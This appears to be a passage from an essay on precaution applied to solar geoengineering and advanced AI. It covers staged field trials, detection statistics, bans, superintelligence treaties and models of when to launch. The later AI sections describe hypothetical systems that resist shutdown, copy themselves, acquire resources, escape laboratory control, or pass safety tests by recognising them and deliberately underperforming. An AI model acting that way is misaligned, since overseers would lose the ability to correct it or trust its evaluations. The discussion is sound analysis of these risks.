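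This account of precaution is more convincing, because Wewerinke-Singh's version would have to treat continued warming as the safe default. A rule against any course that might disrupt the climate would forbid both spraying and not spraying, so it fails Steel's test of consistency. But her group may still be right that small tests reveal nothing about the hazards that matter. If so, research improves safety much less than its supporters say.

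### Whether a small test can show anything

Alan Robock, a climatologist at Rutgers University, and three co-authors argued in 2010 that nobody can test the technique without fully deploying it. They accepted that an aircraft could release some gas and measure the first droplets. But during a deployment, new gas would enter air that already contained droplets, and these would grow larger than those that volcanic eruptions typically produce. Nobody could study that growth in clean air. The philosopher Martin Bunzl, one of the co-authors, said that a doctor can try a vaccine on one person, but nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere" (quoted in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is 'Untested and Untestable'*).

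Their second reason was noise. Temperatures vary from year to year by themselves, so a small cooling is hard to see. A rough calculation shows how hard. Suppose the natural variation has a standard deviation *σ* of 0.1 °C, and scientists compare the average of *n* years before the spraying with the average of *n* years during it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). For a cooling *S* to be twice that error,

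*n* = 8(*σ*/*S*)².

Halving the cooling therefore quadruples the wait. The table uses 0.12 °C per million tonnes, a middle value in Reflective's range.

| Sulphur dioxide each year | Cooling | Years of spraying before it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million tonnes | 0.48 °C | less than 1 |
| 1 million tonnes | 0.12 °C | about 6 |
| 250,000 tonnes | 0.03 °C | about 90 |
| 25,000 tonnes | 0.003 °C | about 9,000 |

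Even these figures are optimistic, because the oceans take decades to respond and the greenhouse effect is changing at the same time. Two eruptions that each released 1.5 to 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, in 2008 and 2009, had no measurable effect on the climate. Regional rainfall varies far more than global temperature, so effects on it are harder to detect. Robock and his colleagues estimated that a useful experiment might need 5 million tonnes a year for a decade, which could reduce the rain that more than 2 billion people depend on for food.

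MacMynowski and colleagues disputed part of this. In their model, most places responded almost in proportion to the dimming, so a weak test was informative about a strong intervention. Switching the cooling on and off would also help distinguish its effects from natural variation, which would not follow the same pattern. They found that a ten-year test with about a tenth of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide could put an upper limit on the climate's response. The limit would be loose, because scientists could be 90 percent confident only that the response was no more than 1.5 °C above their estimate.

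They largely agreed with Robock on the harder questions. Measuring the temperature response to within 25 percent would take several decades even with a much stronger dimming, and measuring the response of regional rainfall would take longer. No short test could reveal slow changes, such as shifts in ocean circulation. Their model dimmed the sun, so it left out the problem of growing droplets. They also admitted that "sub-scale deployment" would be an accurate name for such a test.

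Learning from full deployment would also be slow. Petchetti and Visioni used existing simulations of five ways of spraying, each designed to bring warming down to 1 °C, to train a program to recognise which one was in use from yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice. It could do so reliably only after 8 to 14 years. Its best accuracy was 87 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and it needed data from many regions at once. The simulations came from a single climate model, with only three for each strategy, so the actual wait could differ.

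### Four phases

In September 2026 Reflective published a research plan that starts from the decision people would eventually have to make. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) explains that the plan borrows from clinical trials, in which doctors learn what they can from a small dose before trying a larger one. The plan has 45 research activities in four phases. It is staged testing in the full sense because independent reviewers would have to judge all the evidence against criteria set in advance before Phases 2 and 3.

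| Phase | What people would do | What they could learn | What they could not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | use models, laboratories and existing observations | the likely effects of different ways of spraying | how gas from an aircraft behaves in the real stratosphere |
| 1 | release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide at a time | how droplets form and grow over days to weeks | how they grow over months, or any effect on climate |
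| 2 | release about 25,000 tonnes in a season, perhaps for several years | how far droplets spread, how long they last and how much light they reflect | how temperature and rainfall respond |
| 3 | cool the planet slowly and monitor it | the climate's response, after years or decades | slow changes in the oceans, until long after they begin |

Phase 1 would need at least two field seasons, with one or two releases in each. Reflective calculates that 10 tonnes is less than 2 percent of what the world's aircraft emit in a day and would change the temperature by at most a hundred-thousandth of a degree. A second aircraft and balloons would follow the plume for two to four weeks. If the plume thinned out quickly, there might be too few of the larger droplets to measure.

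According to Reflective's *Methodology*, the models disagree by more than a factor of two about cooling per tonne, and Phase 1 could cut that uncertainty by about a quarter. Differences in droplet size account for about 40 percent of the disagreement, and the experiment might settle about 60 percent of that, which gives 24 percent. These are essentially shares of variance, the square of the spread, so a 24 percent reduction would narrow the range by only about 13 percent. Reflective's estimate for Phase 2, a reduction of up to two thirds, refers to the range, so Phase 2 could add much more than a comparison of a quarter with two thirds suggests.

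Phase 2 is also no longer a small test. Large aircraft would release about 250 tonnes a day for a season, according to Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment*. The total would still be less than a tenth of what the Ruang volcano in Indonesia released in 2024 without any measurable effect on climate, so the physical danger looks low. The political danger is greater, because the aircraft and ground stations would be similar to those needed for deployment. Reflective acknowledges that a decision to go ahead with the test would probably mean governments were seriously considering deployment.

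This phase would partly answer Robock's first objection, since scientists could watch droplets grow for months. But 25,000 tonnes is only half a percent of the 5 million tonnes a year he had in mind. Scientists would still have to rely on models to predict whether droplets behave the same way in a cloud hundreds of times as dense.

His second objection still holds. Before Phase 3, nobody would have observed any effect of spraying on temperature or rain, so reviewers would have to rely on forecasts from better models. The comparison with clinical trials fails here, because the last phase before a drug's approval compares patients who take it with patients who do not, and spraying the whole planet would leave no untreated group.

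Phase 3 need not begin at full strength. Unlike a gene drive, the particles do not multiply, and they fall out of the atmosphere if people stop adding them. A coalition of governments could start with 0.1 °C of cooling, a level at which a sudden stop would do little harm, and wait for evidence of the effects. But even by the optimistic formula above, the effect on global temperature would take about eight years to detect, and a change in one country's rainfall could take much longer. If leaders were spraying because of a climate emergency, they would be tempted to raise the dose before they had that evidence.

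Reflective estimates that reaching the decision about Phase 3 would take 10 to 22 years and cost $370 million to $1.36 billion. Gruener stresses that the lower figures are minimums that assume early funding and close coordination. The cost is small compared with the possible damage from warming or from a badly designed deployment. Gruener says the plan will have succeeded if it shows that the technique is a bad idea. For that to count as success, reviewers must be free to stop the programme even after hundreds of people have built careers on it.

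### Experiments that people stopped

So far, whether field trials go ahead has depended little on their physical risk. In 2011, British scientists in the SPICE project planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose hanging from a balloon and spray it into the air. The water was harmless, but campaigners saw the trial as a first step towards deployment. The funders delayed it to allow more public discussion, and the team cancelled it in 2012 because of a dispute over a patent application and the lack of rules for such research.

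Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science policy who followed the project closely, argued that a trial like SPICE also tests who will control a technology and whether the public will trust them. He concluded that engineers cannot decide alone what counts as a safe experiment. He proposed "collective experimentation", in which the public helps decide which questions a trial should answer, what would count as failure and whether it should happen at all. This resembles van de Poel's conditions on approval and influence, and the public's involvement would start before anyone had designed the equipment.

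An American project met a similar end. Scientists at Harvard wanted to release a small amount of material from a balloon and study how the particles interacted with air and light. One aim, according to carbondioxide-removal.eu's *Project* (2017), was to find particles that would reduce or avoid ozone loss. In 2021 they planned to test the balloon in Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024.

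Less careful people have meanwhile gone ahead. SRM360, a site that reports on the field, describes a balloon that released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, and a company, Make Sunsets, that has launched balloons since 2023 and sells unverified "cooling credits". Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* says that publicly visible experiments have met strong opposition and sometimes been cancelled, while similar work advances out of sight. This pattern could give scientists a reason to disclose less about their work.

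Some funders still support open trials. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is paying for one that will carry mineral dust into the stratosphere in a box and bring it back for analysis, according to SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*. That trial and a 10-tonne release are both "small", but they raise quite different questions. *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* proposes classifying trials by features such as material, place and purpose as well as scale, which would let regulators approve the box trial without committing themselves to the 10-tonne release.

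### Bans and private money

Opponents would rather have one clear prohibition. In 2022 a group of scholars proposed an international Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would promise not to fund development of solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it, and to oppose it in international bodies. Hundreds of researchers have signed in support. Their main argument is that no existing institution could control the planet's temperature fairly, and that more research will not create one.

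Some governments have moved to ban solar geoengineering on their own. Mexico announced in 2023 that it would prohibit experiments, after Make Sunsets launched balloons there without permission. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, partly in response to a false belief that aircraft already spray secret chemicals. A state can stop trials on its own territory, but it cannot keep out particles released elsewhere, which winds would carry over its borders within weeks.

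Private funding has grown in the meantime. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, published by Geoengineering Monitor, a group that opposes the technique, reports that research funding almost tripled in 2025 and that Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million for outdoor experiments, the largest funding round in the field. Stardust is developing its own particle, and its investors will profit only if someone buys it. That is a stronger conflict of interest than the one Kent saw when physicists at CERN reviewed the safety of their own collider. A government that refused to fund research but did not restrict companies would make the problem worse.

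More than 250 people from six continents discussed such interventions at a summit in Reykjavik in October 2026, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised it, told Heatmap that existing climate policy could no longer lead to a safe future. The organisers had offered to pay travel expenses for people from poorer countries, according to ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit*. Even so, people from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities were a small share of those present, according to DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, written by two participants whose organisation works on fair decisions about the technique. It also describes pressure from some participants to speed up the field with fewer constraints. By Stilgoe's standard, the summit came early enough but left out many of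 the people who would bear the consequences.

### Who could act alone

Cutting emissions is expensive for each country and benefits everyone, so countries are tempted to leave it to others. With spraying, the risk is that one country does more than others want, which economists call the free-driver problem. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that the first 15 years of a modest programme would cost an average of about 2.25 billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford. A country that wants 1 °C of cooling can therefore impose it on neighbours that want only 0.3 °C.

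Not everyone could carry out solar geoengineering, even at a low price. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a Harvard researcher's conclusion that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. This fits the scale of the operation, which would require hundreds or thousands of special aircraft to fly for years. Nobody could hide such a fleet, and stronger countries would have time to decide whether to tolerate it.

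In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner (2019) described another route, in which many private actors would each contribute a little, perhaps with the quiet support of a government. They thought it was technically possible and affordable. But if balloons carried the sulphur dioxide, 2 kilograms each, cooling the planet by about 0.1 °C would take roughly 500 million balloons a year, or 1.4 million a day.

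A large state, or a company working for one, is a more realistic worry. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, warns that governments and firms increasingly seem to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. A powerful country that sprayed with good intentions might still be blamed whenever a neighbour's harvest failed. Petchetti and Visioni's results suggest that for the first decade nobody could easily prove or refute such a claim from the weather alone. *From Particles to Policy* proposes tagging the particles so that monitors could identify who had released them. Governments would still have to agree beforehand on how to judge whether those particles had caused a drought and who should pay for it.

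## Advanced artificial intelligence

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might have aims and might hide them, unlike carbon dioxide and sulphate droplets, which behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. The main worry is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying. Their models already write most of the companies' code, do a growing share of their research, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

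The heads of these companies have acknowledged the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

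The fear starts from how engineers make these systems. They use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until an AI model's answers score well. They do not write the model's goals line by line, and nobody can fully interpret the result. The alignment problem is how to make a system pursue what people actually want. A system with almost any other goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. If it were also much more capable than people, they might be unable to stop it.

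Amodei distrusts predictions from such general reasoning because he has often seen neat stories about AI turn out wrong. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Amodei should explain what in his experience makes the reasoning fail.

### A ban until superintelligence is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (dated 2026), lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Frank Wilczek, one of the physicists who reviewed the safety of the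 Brookhaven collider.

The statement reverses the usual burden of proof. In most countries a company may train a more capable model unless a government shows that it should not. Under the prohibition, nobody could build superintelligence until its developers had convinced scientists and the public. This applies the strong version of the precautionary principle to one technology. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, says the proposal only requires adequate safety measures for something its own developers think might cause human extinction.

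Limiting the ban to superintelligence avoids part of Sunstein's objection, because people could keep using existing AI. But the ban would still prevent people from using superintelligence against disease and other dangers. Consensus may also be impossible to reach if the decisive evidence can come only from a working superintelligence. Scientists might still move toward consensus by studying weaker systems and looking for methods that should keep working as systems improve, but someone would have to decide how much agreement is enough.

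The institute published a poll with the statement. In the poll, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent do not want a race to superintelligence. His conclusion is too strong, because some of the 95 percent may want both regulation and a fast pace.

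### Treaties and slower schedules

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted a treaty to show how a ban could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

- below 10²² operations, no approval
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, approval and monitoring
- above 10²⁴, prohibition

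Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the treaty's limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, outside monitored buildings. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let companies train more capable models with the same number of operations.

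Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up America's lead, and that it would hurt financial markets and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they think racing is worse. They also accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in different countries would gradually increase their systems' abilities and publish nearly everything except the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. This is closer to staged testing than a ban, because development would continue while outsiders checked it. It is easier to verify that a date has arrived than that a consensus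 exists, but nobody can know now whether the methods will be ready in 2040.

### What not knowing implies

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks such plans rest on an illusion of foresight. In his March 2023 essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, later reprinted by The Free Press, he argued that nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw the consequences of the printing press, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era foresaw where it would lead. He thinks people who reason their way to an AI catastrophe are fooling themselves, partly because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together. He considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction.

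Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge". He thought the stable period that most living Americans had known was ending anyway, and that AI at least offered large benefits. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it. In a later interview, announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he said that people who worry about AI are too ready to give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain.

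Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to assume that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Not knowing what the ship would do would be no reason to relax.

Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejected three candidates:

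- **New inventions have never killed everyone.** This makes the base rate zero. But if AI is more like a new, more intelligent species, the base rate is close to 100 percent, because Alexander thinks earlier human species were wiped out by their successors. Someone has to argue for one comparison over the other.
- **Extinction is only one of many possible outcomes.** Listing a hundred things the aliens might want does not make each of them 1 percent likely.
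- **Nobody has proved the danger.** Early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors treated a lack of studies on transmission between people as evidence that there was none.

He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent and asked Cowen for a number.

Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but he is wrong to say that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. Ignorance alone does not justify a low or a high probability. His rule treats "true" and "false" as equally likely only because there are two of them, which is the same mistake as giving each of the aliens' hundred motives a probability of 1 percent.

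Cowen's best point is that a world without advanced AI is also unpredictable, and it holds. However, he applies his agnosticism unevenly. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that AI could prolong American power, and both are forecasts of the kind he says nobody can make.

### Staking everything

Alexander has also argued that people should not stake everything even on a good bet. The reasoning comes from a rule for gamblers that John Kelly published in 1956. Suppose a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, and a gambler who bets on heads doubles her stake or loses it. If she bets all her money on each of ten tosses, her expected wealth grows to 58 times what she started with. But she has a 94 percent chance of losing everything, and the average is high only because she occasionally wins all ten. Kelly's rule is to bet half of her money each time. Her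 wealth then grows by about 14 percent per toss in the long run, and she never runs out.

The rule shows why a high average outcome is a poor guide when one loss would prevent any further bets. It is hard to apply to AI, because nobody can stake only part of humanity's survival. It also assumes a particular attitude to money, and a gambler who cared only about her average wealth would be right to bet everything.

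Häggström makes the ethical argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi with a family in the back, stopping at a drawbridge that has begun to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that AI companies are taking a similar gamble with eight billion people, without reliable estimates of the risk and, unlike the driver, without asking.

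Häggström accepts that no activity is free of risk and that a chance of 10⁻³⁰ would not matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no number for himself, but he thinks the present risk is far above any he could accept and that developers should have to show that the risk is small.

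Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If each new model had an independent 2 percent chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk across those releases to 2 percent, each could carry at most about 0.06 percent. The risks are unlikely to be independent, however. A model that is barely more capable than the last adds little danger, while the first one able to overpower people might carry nearly all of it. A regulator would therefore need to watch for jumps in capability as well as count releases.

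Like van de Poel, he thinks giving every person a veto is unworkable. He asks instead for democratic approval after elections in which well-informed voters have considered the risk. He later suggested approval by a solid majority of the world's population.

The taxi comparison makes the choice look easier than it is, because saving five minutes is a trivial benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will die fairly soon without it.

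### The case for going ahead

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so a long delay would condemn many people who might otherwise have lived. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately then gives them more expected years than never launching it if

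(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any *x* below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

Competition with rivals is another reason to go ahead. Cowen asked whether Americans should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a weaker one against a treaty. If a government believes that superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens too, it gains nothing by winning the race and mainly needs to know that others have stopped. Häggström adds that China's leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than America's do. But a government that expects to control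 the technology may still be tempted to cheat.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the whole picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to unfold over decades because, although new methods may appear quickly, hospitals, courts and factories take much longer to reorganise their work around them. People would have time to keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They prefer building resilience to trying to stop AI from spreading. For example, governments can strengthen defences against cyberattacks, whoever carries them out. They warn that confining AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

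Their account fits most uses of AI, and many of the measures they recommend are worth taking even if they are wrong about superintelligence. It fits AI research less well, because a company can use a new model to work on its own code without waiting for a hospital or a court to adopt it. A system could escape control inside a laboratory before it had spread through the economy. Resilience also works only if people can survive the errors, as Wildavsky came to accept.

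Supporters of development also argue that people learn how to make AI safe by working with real systems. OpenAI has long defended gradual release as a way to learn from how its models are used. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments, which can reveal harms while people can still limit them. He also recommends changes that would make it easier to stop using AI. Bostrom expects researchers to make unusually fast progress once they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that roughly matches people across most tasks. They could then examine the actual system and use its help instead of guessing about its design.

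This is a strong argument for studying new systems, but researchers can study them without selling them to the public. They can test a model in a closed laboratory and delay its release.

### Growth against survival

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In one version, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, AI speeds up growth but has a 1 percent chance of ending the world each year, or about a one in three chance over 40 years. Jones found that people with logarithmic utility, for whom every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, could find a gamble of that size worthwhile. People whose relative risk aversion is 2 or more are very cautious.

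A simplified example shows why. Suppose, purely for illustration, that life at today's level of consumption has a value of 6 and extinction has a value of 0. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking to become permanently richer.

| Relative risk aversion | Value of each doubling of consumption | 10 times richer | 50 times richer | 1,000 times richer | Infinitely richer |
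|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.69 every time | 28% | 39% | 54% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 0.5, then half as much each time | 13% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.375, then a quarter as much each time | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

In the first row, the value of being richer has no upper limit, so a large enough gain justifies almost any risk. Houlden (2024), summarizing Jones's paper for non-economists, makes the same point about AI that would bring infinite growth. In the other rows, the value approaches a ceiling, and beyond the first tenfold increase hardly any extra risk is worth taking. As in Weitzman's dismal theorem, the result depends on assumptions about extreme cases that nobody has observed.

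People can rationally accept more risk from AI if it would also lengthen their lives, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as a person gets richer. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and each year counted equally, accepting any risk below 50 percent would raise expected years of life, however much people valued extra money. Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model, too, tolerate far more risk once AI also reduces deaths. People who expect mainly cheaper goods from AI should therefore be much more cautious than people who expect it to cure ageing.

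### Slow adoption

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics who signed the superintelligence statement, studied a less extreme danger with Todd Lensman. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology grows faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back.

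They assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it after a disaster, and the damage in each would be one to five times that sector's output.

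A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. The sectors with the least potential for damage adopt it first. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 percent.

The case for adopting a better technology more slowly is that the damage is proportional to the technology's power, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, where a short delay matters little. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they suggest is keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

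Three changes to the assumptions weaken or reverse the result:

- **The damage is small.** If a sector produces more with the technology than the disaster destroys, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.
- **People learn by using it.** Early adoption in a few sectors may then be a useful experiment.
- **Rules can prevent misuse.** Faster adoption can then be best.

The first two are the points on which Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with supporters of a ban. The model also leaves out extinction. It is about when banks or schools should adopt AI, so it supports a ban on building superintelligence only indirectly.

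### When to launch

Bostrom's larger question is how long to wait if safety research is making progress. His basic model starts with a risk *p* that superintelligence kills everyone if someone launches it today, and the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. While people wait, some of them die of other causes. If *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, the best waiting time is

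*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, to match the life expectancies above. The table applies the formula.

| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
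| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| **Launch once the risk is down to** | **69%** | **19%** | **3.4%** | **1.0%** |

Very slow progress can shorten the wait because waiting then mostly wastes lives, and very fast progress can shorten it because the danger soon passes. The last row shows that the acceptable risk depends on how much safer another year would make superintelligence, compared with how many people would die during that year, and not on how dangerous superintelligence is today. Someone who put the present risk at 80 percent and expected it to fall by 10 percent a year would wait about 14 years, which roughly matches the AI Futures Project's date of 2040.

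Assuming that one person in 40 dies this year because people have an average of 40 years left makes them too impatient. Most people are young and most deaths come late, so the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites are only about 0.8 percent of the population a year. At that rate, the acceptable risk in the 10 percent column falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, though it would rise again as today's population aged.

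Whose lives count makes an even larger difference. Bostrom considers only people alive now. If someone cares about the survival of humanity, and other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it each year until superintelligence removes them, the best choice is to wait longer. When launching superintelligence now carries a 50 percent risk, and that risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait grows from about 9 years to 38, and the acceptable risk at launch falls to just under 1 percent. Even then, waiting forever is not the best choice unless people can remove the other dangers by different means. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would accept even more.

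Bostrom also argues that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less to them. The opposite can be true if life after a successful launch would be much better, since they would then be impatient for it to start. If doctors found another way to slow ageing, waiting would become less deadly. The old, the ill and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner.

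He then drops the assumption of steady progress. In his later models, research goes fastest just after engineers reach AGI, so the best plan is often to get there quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the value of a short pause also depends on how much danger still lies ahead and how much of the new knowledge will still be useful when that danger arrives. An early pause may therefore be wasted if the methods researchers develop do not work on later systems.

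A late pause works only if someone is willing and able to stop when continuing is most tempting. Bostrom notes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead of its rivals. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret or military projects, a temporary halt could become permanent, and enforcing it could require an oppressive state. If computer chips and methods kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards might be explosive.

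Häggström found Bostrom's paper reckless. He thinks many people also care about future generations, and that hardly anyone would accept a large risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but launching the AI would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy people who could safely have waited. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Its main use is to show what people have to assume to justify a launch. A risk of extinction in the tens of percent is acceptable only under very particular assumptions about safety research and whose future matters.

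### How AI differs from the climate

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a few companies can build the most advanced AI. Training it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies make them, so Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find and monitor the chips. AI resembles CFCs in this respect, and it too has a possible substitute. The signatories of the 2025 statement want companies to build controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. These tools are harder to distinguish from the AI they would replace than one gas is from another, because a system that is good at designing drugs may be good at other things. If training methods keep improving, smaller groups will also be able to do the same work with fewer chips, which would make AI less like CFCs and a treaty harder to enforce.

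AI is also easier to test than the atmosphere. Engineers can copy a model, keep the copy in a closed laboratory, change one thing and run it again. Companies already test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make weapons. They also set limits on these abilities and promise not to release models that exceed them.

Häggström doubts that these tests will work when they matter most. No set of tests can cover everything that millions of users will try, and people have kept discovering new abilities in models months after release. A model that is good at manipulating people might also put the testers at risk. He is struck by how much the language of OpenAI's 2023 test report on GPT-4 resembles the atomic scientists' study of whether a bomb could ignite the air. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources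 without help, called for further research, and released the model.

The most fundamental difference is that the system being tested may affect the result. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that a nuclear weapon is an instrument rather than an agent. It cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. A superintelligent system might do all three, and it might behave well in tests because it detects that it is being tested.

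Suppose a new system has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. Safe systems always pass a test, and dangerous ones pass 20 percent of the time. After the system passes three independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to less than 1 percent. But if half of all dangerous systems can recognise a test and behave safely during it, three passes lower the chance only to 34 percent. More tests of the same kind barely help, because nearly all the dangerous systems that have passed three times are ones that will always pass.

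Häggström points out that OpenAI, in its 2025 safety rules, said it was still learning to detect when models deliberately underperform in tests. Researchers can try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or look for signs of deception inside the model. Until one of these methods is reliable, a good test result is much weaker evidence about a very capable AI than about a drug or a bridge.
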